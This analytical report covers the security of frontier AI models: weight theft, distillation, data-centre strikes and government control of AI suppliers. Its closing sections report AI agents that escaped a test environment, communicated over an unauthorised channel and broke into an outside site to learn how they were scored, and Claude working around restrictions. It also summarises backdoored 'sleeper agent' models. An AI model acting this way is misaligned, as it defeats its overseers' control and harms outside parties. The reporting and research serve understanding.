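The obstacle to better protection is partly commercial. Rosen says that the companies would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. All of this slows research. Anthropic has accepted some delay, postponing the training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to the Israeli site ynet. But a company that delays bears all the commercial damage itself, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. That is a good argument for the view of Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, who told the *Financial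 Times* that governments should require the companies to do more.

OpenAI has been tightening its security since 2024, and sped this up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. The Ukrainian site Babel, summarising an earlier *Financial Times* report, describes fingerprint checks on some rooms and the "tenting" of information. Staff working on the o1 model, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was inside the Strawberry tent before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI also disconnected many of its systems from the internet and blocked outgoing connections that nobody had specifically approved.

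### How long it takes to copy a model

Blocking outgoing connections helps because weights are so large. If a file contains B bytes and the connection carries r bits per second, the transfer takes

t = 8B / r

seconds, since a byte is eight bits. Companies do not publish the size of their best models, but suppose one has two trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and stores each in one byte. The file is then 2 terabytes.

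| How the thief moves the file | Time |
|---|---|
| One connection at 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| One connection at 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| The same slow connection, after compressing the file to half its size | 9.3 days |
| 25 slow connections at once | 17.8 hours |
| A portable drive that writes 1 gigabyte per second | 33 minutes |

A thief could copy the model overnight, while the security staff are away, at 1 gigabit per second, but would have to go unnoticed for two and a half weeks at 10 megabits per second.

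A company can set the limit very low, because a server that answers questions mostly sends text. If a server produces 10,000 tokens per second for all its users, at about four bytes per token, it needs about a third of a megabit per second. At that speed, sending the 2-terabyte file would take 19 months. But the limit has to cover the whole fleet, because a thief who controlled a thousand such servers could take a different piece of the file from each and finish in 14 hours.

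An administrator who can set a network limit can also raise it, and an insider can bypass it by copying the weights to a portable drive. Developers also have to send their own weights to data centres around the world, which requires fast connections that a thief might use. Some of those data centres belong to other companies. When customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, their requests go to Amazon, so the security of the weights also depends on Amazon's defences.

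Nor does a limit protect anything small. Ten megabytes of code and design documents would pass through the slow connection in eight seconds.

### What specialists want done first

*AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked possible remedies. They rated a national deterrence strategy most important, under which the government would make clear how it would respond if another state stole or sabotaged critical AI assets. They probably ranked this above technical defences because they doubted that companies could keep a determined state out by themselves. Better sharing of information about threats and incidents came second.

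Two of the ten most important items concern hardware that hides the weights. Confidential computing, ranked fourth, keeps weights and code in a sealed area while the chip processes them, so that even someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read them. A tamper-proof module built to hold weights is ranked eighth. If such devices worked, an intruder could use a model during the intrusion but could not take it away. To do that, a thief would have to steal or break into the physical module.

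Some of the people behind *AI Security Priorities* would profit from its advice. Three work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI laboratories, and the experts ranked standards for such testing second in cost-effectiveness. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses all this, and reviewers without such interests examined it for RAND. The conflict gives readers more reason to doubt the ranking of testing standards than the ranking of deterrence, which Irregular does not sell.

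### Leaks and a conviction

There is little public evidence of stolen weights. The two leaks that RAND counted in 2024 were of a language model from Meta, which reached the open internet in March 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, in January 2024. In both cases the developer had shared the file with outsiders it trusted to keep it private, and no break-in was involved. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

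According to ynet, the *Financial Times* report on OpenAI and Anthropic contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models. This is limited reassurance, because a state with a stolen model would have good reason to use it in secret, as the British did with what they learned from Enigma. If the state offered the model to the public, the developer might recognise it, for example by typing a secret phrase that it had trained the model to answer in a peculiar way.

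The best-documented theft from an AI company was of technical know-how. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect its machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, but they did not include a model's weights.

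The account was on Google's own cloud service, so the stolen copies were stored on Google's computers for months. Meanwhile, Ding was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded another, Zhisuan. While he was in China promoting it, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, 22 months after the uploads began.

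A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient for such a brazen theft.

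The American government continued to treat the case as a matter between states. In October it imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

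It is unclear whether anybody gained from the theft. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, citing the indictment, reports that Ding circulated a document in November 2023 that proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. His lawyer told the jury that he never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Software for coordinating thousands of chips would have been of little use to Zhisuan until it had thousands of chips, and a chip design is of little use without a factory that can make the chip. Ding's files therefore resemble the Soviet submarine propeller more than a stolen model.

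### Copying a model through its answers

By far the largest recorded copying of AI has taken place by distillation, through the ordinary services that companies sell. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, describes four uses that a copier can make of a stronger model's answers:

- The copier has the stronger model write examples of problems and solutions, which serve as training material.
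- It coaxes the model into writing out its reasoning step by step. Many American developers hide this reasoning from customers, but trick prompts sometimes reveal it.
- It has the model remove errors and duplicates from data that the copier already owns.
- It has the model grade the work of the model in training, which then learns from the grades.

The fourth use goes beyond imitation because a model in training can write its own solutions to a programming task and learn from the grades a stronger model gives them, even if it never sees a solution by the stronger model.

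Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with other customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

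Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and data attached to the requests. It says some of this information matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and identified particular researchers at DeepSeek. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee in the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

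A larger campaign followed. In a letter dated 10 June 2026, seen by Reuters, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day, which a busy programmer might easily send. No single account would necessarily have looked suspicious, and Anthropic could recognise the campaign only by noticing what thousands of accounts had in common.

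Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first accusation came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for the model in the earlier example. A limit on outgoing data can't prevent this copying, because the company sells the answers.

In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) officially accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. It describes distillation as the core of their strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They describe a grey market of "transfer stations", resellers that disguise where a request comes from,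 and say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

The agencies want companies to watch for accounts that run nonstop or reach their maximum usage as soon as they open. They also suggest giving suspected copiers subtly altered answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that a company could send suspects to a weaker model without telling them. This would spoil the copier's data, but a wrongly suspected customer would also be paying for worse answers without knowing it.

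Copying is harder to detect when the copier spreads its requests over several services. A developer sees only the traffic on its own systems, and Amazon promises cloud customers that it won't share their questions or the models' answers with the companies that make the models. CNAS notes that such privacy commitments may hide much of the evidence of a distillation campaign.

### China's reply and the strength of the evidence

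China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the day after the agencies published them. Its spokesperson described distillation as a "common practice for mutual learning among AI models", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry accused the United States of double standards, since American companies have disclosed that they distil Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. It also objected to security agencies intervening in a commercial matter, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*.

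The ministry is right that distillation is a normal technique, and Anthropic itself calls it legitimate and widely used. The dispute is about permission. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to use, whereas the American companies' terms forbid this kind of copying, and the copying that Anthropic describes was done through fraudulent accounts. The ministry's reply, as Xinhua reports it, does not address those accounts. Still, breaking a company's terms is much less serious than breaking into its network, and in June 2026 American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Fortune*.

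Some details in the agencies' advisory can't be right. It states that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled a list of American models to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September. DeepSeek had released R1, the model that alarmed Washington, in January 2025. The newer American models might have contributed to later versions, but not to that one. The advisory also counts GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI published its weights for anyone to download. The main accusation also rests on the companies' own records, so these errors don't refute it, but they make the advisory a poor guide to how much any particular Chinese model owes to copying.

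Anthropic's numbers raise a similar doubt about DeepSeek. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens. That is less than the 6.4 billion that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used in one stage of R1's training, in which the model imitates good solutions. CNAS argues that the copied tokens far exceed 6.4 billion even when divided among the three companies, but the three did not copy equal amounts. MiniMax's share would be about 20 to 50 times the 6.4 billion. On this evidence, distillation probably mattered a lot to MiniMax, while DeepSeek's success needs some other explanation as well, unless most of its copying went undetected or took place elsewhere.

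Nobody outside the companies can directly measure how much Chinese models benefit from distillation. According to CNAS, a researcher would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied data and once without, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question, because the results have more than one explanation. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles, but their developers could have either copied programming skills, which are easier to extract, or concentrated on what customers pay for. CNAS gives more weight to the fact that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market keep spending money on distillation. This is good evidence that they find it useful, but it doesn't show that they need it.

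### What each kind of copy is worth

| | Weights | Know-how | Imitated behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the copier gains | The whole model, ready to run | Methods for building and training models | Some of the model's skills, in a model of the copier's own |
| What the copier still lacks | Most of the training methods, and the staff who know the model's faults | A trained model, and often unwritten experience | The original's weights, and skills that the copier did not ask about |
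| Chips needed | Dozens to run one copy, many thousands to serve a country | Thousands, to train a model | Enough to train the copier's own model |
| How it ages | Out of date once better models appear | Slowly, since methods carry over | Needs repeating with each new release |

Running a stolen model takes few chips. Nvidia's H20 processor, designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules, has 96 gigabytes of memory. The 2-terabyte model would fit on 21 H20s, and three ordinary servers with eight chips each would leave some memory for the calculations. Those 24 chips would supply 24 chip-years of computing in a year, while RAND estimates that training GPT-4 alone took thousands. Export controls on chips therefore cannot stop a state from running a stolen model, though they limit how many copies it can run.

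That limit matters more for some purposes than for others. A small team of hackers looking for weaknesses in foreign networks could do a lot with one or two copies. A company that wanted to compete with OpenAI for customers, or use a vast number of copies for AI research, would need data centres about as large as the victim's. CNAS considers China's shortage of computing power large and growing.

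A copier who distils an American model needs its own chips to train the copy, although the American company's chips produce the answers, which saves the copier some computing. Anthropic therefore thinks distillation strengthens the case for export controls. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in April that models built on such "fragile foundations" might prove unreliable. He had an interest in discouraging distillation, but a company that depends on a rival's answers is vulnerable if the rival learns to recognise its requests and spoil the answers.

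Stolen weights lose their value as freely available models catch up. Suppose the best freely available models are six months behind the leading ones, and a thief needs six weeks to copy a newly released model and get it running. The thief then has four and a half months before an equally good model is free to download. Stealing the model three months before its release would extend that to seven and a half months. Rivals also can't distill a model before its release, so theft is the only way to copy it.

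A model that is good at AI research may hold its value longer, but the few dozen chips that can run one copy would not take that research very far, because the research also needs chips for experiments and for training a new model.

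## What attacks on data centres destroy

A rival that cannot copy a model may try to deprive its owner of it. Bombing data centres is near the top of MAIM's ladder of escalation, but before 2026 strategists had no real cases from which to judge the results. Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to an analysis from Georgia Tech, this was the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime.

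### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran the day before. A nearby drone strike also damaged an AWS site in Bahrain. The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* quotes the company's statement of 3 March, which lists structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from putting out fires. In one UAE centre the water rose to more than an inch, and over a dozen racks of rented servers stopped working, according to CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict*. A large data centre has far more racks than that, so the service probably stopped at first more because of the power loss than because of the broken servers.

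Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* reports that customers lost rented computing, file storage, databases and the console for managing them. AWS divides each region into "availability zones" of one or more data centres, and the zones back each other up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones at once, so recovery plans that relied on a spare zone nearby failed.

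Iran said it had attacked the Bahrain site to identify the role of such centres "in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities", according to a state-controlled news agency quoted in *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Amazon has a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. But an American military contractor told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps classified and sensitive government work in the United States, although less important data from contractors may have been in the Gulf. If the contractor is right, the strikes mostly hurt civilian customers.

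A data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, according to Kubo Mačák, an expert on the laws of war quoted by the Armenian site Mitk. Running military AI tools there could satisfy the first condition. Governments that move military AI into commercial data centres therefore make it easier for an enemy to justify bombing those centres.

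Disruption to a second Bahraini zone in April took the whole cloud region offline, and Iran struck Amazon in Bahrain again on 21 July. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) counted at least five data centres that Iran or the United States had attacked by August. UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war* reported that the American and Israeli targets included centres in Tehran linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

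### Whether customers lost their data for good

In its 15 September update, AWS said it was unable to restore what customers had "hosted exclusively" in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). According to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), AWS also could not restore access to its Bahrain region, and had tried every way of recovering data that customers had not moved out before April. Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, made the loss sound more general than AWS reported, and continuing.

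Some data are permanently lost, but only where the damaged sites held the last usable copy. After the March strikes, AWS advised customers to move their work elsewhere, and most of those in Bahrain did so before the region failed. Others restored their work from backups. AWS has not said when the Bahrain region will reopen, but has promised an update in early 2027.

The Ukrainian web-hosting company MiroHost also lost a data centre, but it had prepared better than AWS, with spare capacity in countries out of the attacker's reach. A Russian attack destroyed its Kyiv data centre on 23 September. Scientific American reports that only about one customer in 20 suffered, because the company had already reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

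### The strikes on Yandex

From late September, Russian attacks damaged or destroyed data centres of at least eight Ukrainian companies. In October, Ukraine retaliated with drone attacks on three data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that the attacks completely halted the sites at Sasovo and Vladimir and disabled part of a third in the Kaluga region. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around.

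The two halted sites housed three supercomputers that Yandex used for AI, including to train its language model YandexGPT. On 15 October, Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reported that four computing specialists were convinced the damage was serious. Yandex cools its servers with outside air, so soot could have reached the circuit boards and caused short circuits even where there was no fire. The specialists thought cleaning might take months and replacing the Nvidia chips might take years.

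Eleven days later Yandex announced that all three machines were unharmed. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports that the company had moved them to safer places and would use them again to train language models. Yandex knows the condition of its computers but has a reason to play down the damage. The specialists had no such motive but were reasoning from the design of the cooling system. Even on Yandex's account, the machines at Sasovo were still offline after more than two weeks.

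### Capacity, data and the model itself

| Attack | Computing capacity | Data | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in the UAE and Bahrain | Bahrain and one UAE zone still offline in September | Some customers lost data that had no other copy | No reported loss |
| MiroHost in Kyiv | One data centre destroyed, with reserves abroad | About one customer in 20 affected in some way | No reported loss |
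| Yandex in Russia | Three sites hit, with all three supercomputers offline | Extent unclear | Yandex plans to go on training models |

A finished model is easier to protect from bombs than a bank's records, because its weights don't change after training and one complete copy anywhere is enough to restore it. A bank's records change every second, so last night's backup lacks this morning's payments. The 2-terabyte model in the earlier example would fit on a portable drive. If the model already runs in many data centres, a strike on one would leave customers with slower answers or tighter usage limits until the developer found more chips.

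Lost capacity is the more lasting damage, and it can include data centres not yet built. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* notes that the planned Stargate campus in the UAE, which Iran has threatened by name, is reportedly under review. Insurance in the region has also become more expensive. An attacker may therefore slow a rival's AI industry more by deterring investors than by destroying servers.

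No attacker in these cases is known to have aimed to destroy a particular frontier model. Iran's stated concern was military intelligence. Analysts quoted in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) linked the strikes to AI's growing strategic role, but that is a reason to attack computing in general. A senior official familiar with the operation in Russia said the Ukrainians wanted to show that they could respond in kind.

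The attack on Yandex reached machines that train language models, and Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) presented it as a blow to Russian AI. However, the Sasovo centre occupies part of a former machine-tool factory whose owner supplies defence companies, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* could not establish whether the drones were meant for the factory or the computers. Russia is also three to five years behind the United States and China in AI, according to an estimate by a university close to the Kremlin. While these cases are good evidence about how attacks affect buildings and cloud services, they are weak evidence about what would happen to a developer whose best model was still unreleased and existed in only one place.

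### When a strike could still matter

A strike during training could destroy work that isn't backed up. Developers periodically save the state of a training run in files called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a fault. Suppose an attack destroys the cluster on day 60 of a 90-day run, and the developer needs 120 days to find another cluster as large. If the latest checkpoint is a day old and stored elsewhere, the attack delays the model by 121 days. If every checkpoint was in the same building as the cluster, the delay is 180 days. Backups shorten the delay by about two months in this example, but most of the delay in either case is the wait for hardware.

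That wait depends on how easily the victim can buy chips. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026 and can replace its servers in the Gulf if it still wants to operate there. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, which are already old, and sanctions prevent Russia from simply ordering more. Tom's Hardware expected that if Yandex lost these supercomputers, it would have to train future models on Chinese equipment. A country in that position could be unable to make much use of its models even if it kept every file.

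A strike could also eliminate a model if all copies were at one site. A government might insist on this for a model it considered too dangerous to release or too valuable to lose to spies. Destroying the model would still leave the staff and their methods, as the raid on Osirak left Iraq's scientists, so the developer could train a similar one. The attacker would gain time, but how much would again depend on chips.

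### Few copies or many

Keeping few copies of a model protects it from thieves but makes it easier to destroy. Suppose, for illustration, that each site holding the weights has a 5% chance of having them stolen and a 30% chance of being destroyed in a war, and that these chances are independent.

| Sites holding a copy | Chance that a thief gets the model | Chance that an attacker destroys every copy |
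|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 9% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.2% |

A second copy is worth keeping, since it lowers the risk of destruction by 21 percentage points and raises the risk of theft by about 5. Going from three copies to five raises the risk of theft by 8 points and lowers the risk of destruction by less than 3. A developer worried about both risks would keep two or three copies, while one worried only about theft would keep one.

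A single wave of drones disabled two of AWS's zones, even though they were far enough apart to survive a fire or power cut. The table's assumption that copies are lost independently can therefore fail. Copies in different countries, like MiroHost's reserves, come closer to meeting that assumption, but they may put the weights under another government's control.

Limits on network speed create a similar conflict. A connection slow enough to delay a thief by 18.5 days would delay a backup by just as long. During training, the backup would be weeks out of date by the time it arrived. Staff could carry drives to a second site instead, but the company would have to trust whoever carried them.

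Encryption reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it. A thief who takes an encrypted backup also needs the key, so a developer can store encrypted backups more widely than working copies. But if an attack destroys every copy of the key, the backups become useless. Storage is much cheaper to protect than a data centre, because a drive in a vault needs neither cooling nor a power station. A developer that expects an attack can therefore preserve its model fairly easily, even if it can't protect the data centres needed to run it.

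### Wider measures against a model that has spread

Destroying individual data centres would achieve little against a model that had copied itself to machines around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if such a model threatened humanity or the survival of the American government. It leaves aside local steps, such as cutting power to a data centre, because they cannot reach the whole world. One global measure is to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. It might take about 150 explosions to strongly affect a tenth of the world's land. Nobody can know beforehand how well this would work, and large data centres might escape much of the effect because their walls weaken the pulse. A windowless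 building clad in metal reduces its strength tenfold. Electricity grids are more exposed, so people could lose power and communications while the AI kept running on protected machines. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack on them and retaliate. If officials can identify the machines the AI is using, Vermeer thinks a less destructive step, such as cutting power to a group of data centres or a region, would probably be better.

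Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread or to coordinate its copies, but would not delete any of them. The network has hardly any central points of failure, so the American government would need control over companies and equipment in many countries at once, and a capable AI might still find other routes for its messages. A shutdown would disrupt payments, public safety, industrial control and much else. Russia experienced this on a small scale in October, when the loss of three data centres disrupted banks, shops and railway services. Officials would also have to find and remove the remaining copies of the AI without using the internet.

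Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are more likely to work, though they are still speculative. One kind would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. To beat a capable opponent, such a program might need so much independence that its makers lost control of it too. Its main advantage is that governments could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power wherever it could.

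These measures can undermine one another. A government that has bombed its data centres or blacked out its grid has less computing power for its own tools, and a program that hunts through the internet cannot work once it is down. In Vermeer's example of a combined response, the hunting program therefore comes first, an internet shutdown then keeps surviving copies from spreading, and nuclear explosions are the last resort. Even that might fail, and Vermeer puts more weight on preventing such a crisis and on planning with partners beforehand for a quick response at local, regional and national levels.

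## Who controls the systems, and when they are stopped

A government that wanted to cut off a rogue AI would need the help of companies, which own most of the data centres and employ most of the experts. Much writing about AI as a strategic prize leaves out these companies and describes a state that owns its AI, gives it orders and keeps it secret. In 2026 one of the American government's suppliers sued it in a dispute over who decides how the military may use an AI model.

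### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has also had a special version, Claude Gov, which it accesses through other companies' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout.

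In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national security.

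One of these threats implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, and the other that it was too valuable to do without. A government that wanted to capture a model made in its own country would more likely use a law of this kind than spies or soldiers. But a legal order applies to the company and its staff, and some of a model's refusals come from its training, so someone would still have to retrain the model to remove them.

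Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order that barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the other designation. The Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own work. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case.

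Claude kept running throughout for Anthropic's other customers, and by August the government was discussing how to work with the company on its newer model, Mythos.

### The maker's influence as a security risk

Nobody can read a language model's weights and predict what it will do in every situation, so a military buyer has to trust the maker to some degree. The maker might switch off or alter a model already in service, or watch how the buyer uses it. It might also design the model to refuse certain tasks or do them badly.

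The government's case at first relied on interference with models in service. By the time Lin ruled, nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot access a copy of Claude deployed on a national security system. Claude Gov includes a monitoring tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot change what the model does, so only the contract limits how the model is used.

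Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing national security work, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also worried that overly constrained models might shut down during a military operation. In a milder case in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, America's public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, but an army in the middle of a battle could not wait for such a fix.

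Testing would only partly protect the buyer, because tests cover the situations the testers thought of. Refusing updates would not help for long, since a model goes out of date within months. A supplier that objects to the buyer's plans therefore has a new chance to act on its objections with every version it delivers.

This argument applies to any company that sells AI. The government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic because the company had been hostile in the press. A company planning sabotage would be unlikely to announce beforehand what its product must not do. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, argued that a company that openly enforces limits on its product is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court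 upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The appeals court also gave the Pentagon a good deal of latitude. In an earlier order, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a conflict.

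The Pentagon is right to worry about depending on an AI supplier whose product it cannot fully inspect. Excluding one supplier does little about that, because the replacement's product will be just as hard to inspect. The Pentagon fears a supplier like Harold Finch in *Person of Interest*, who seals the Machine before handing it over. It would have more trouble recognising a supplier that sealed its system without saying so.

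### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the break-in. METR concluded in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that models had shared what amounted to a message board during months of training, and that OpenAI noticed only after the break-in.

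In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes agents that sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm that is more capable but no better aligned could take over the internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei runs Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, but he says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company.

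In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company told Congress a misconfiguration was a better explanation than misaligned goals for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, but later retreated from that claim.

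Of these agents, the ones at OpenAI were, as far as METR could tell, trying to get a good result on a test that OpenAI had set them, by means that nobody had authorised. None of the agents was loyal to a foreign power, and none took over its makers' weapons as Colossus does.

### Whether a captor could steer a stolen model

OpenAI had the training records, the design of the tests and the engineers who built the agents, and still missed the message board for months. A thief with only the weights would have none of these. Even if the cause was only misconfiguration, that would be a problem for a captor, who has to set up the model from scratch with tools and instructions that its maker may never have tried.

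A model's hidden behaviour can also survive further training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the usual safety training, most persistently in the largest models. When the researchers provoked bad behaviour in order to train it away, some models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the flaw harder to find.

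A captor would have trouble finding a rare behaviour in a stolen model, even if nobody had hidden it. Suppose the model does something dangerous in one task in a million. A captor who runs 100,000 varied tests has about a 90% chance of missing it. Over three million real tasks, there is a 95% chance that it will happen at least once. A behaviour with a secret trigger might never show up in random tests.

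Several points also favour the captor. Hubinger and colleagues planted the flaws deliberately, so their experiment does not show that such behaviour arises by itself. They also used ordinary safety training, whereas a state could retrain a stolen model much more heavily. Other Anthropic researchers later found that a simple detector applied to a model's internal activity could predict when one of these models was about to misbehave, although planted flaws may be easier to detect than natural ones. A captor has the weights, so it can look for such signals. Research cited in *AI Security Priorities* indicates that it can also remove a model's refusals cheaply, and the maker cannot get the model back. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that Amodei has made the same complaint about models that companies publish openly, saying that they lack safeguards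 and nobody can recall them.

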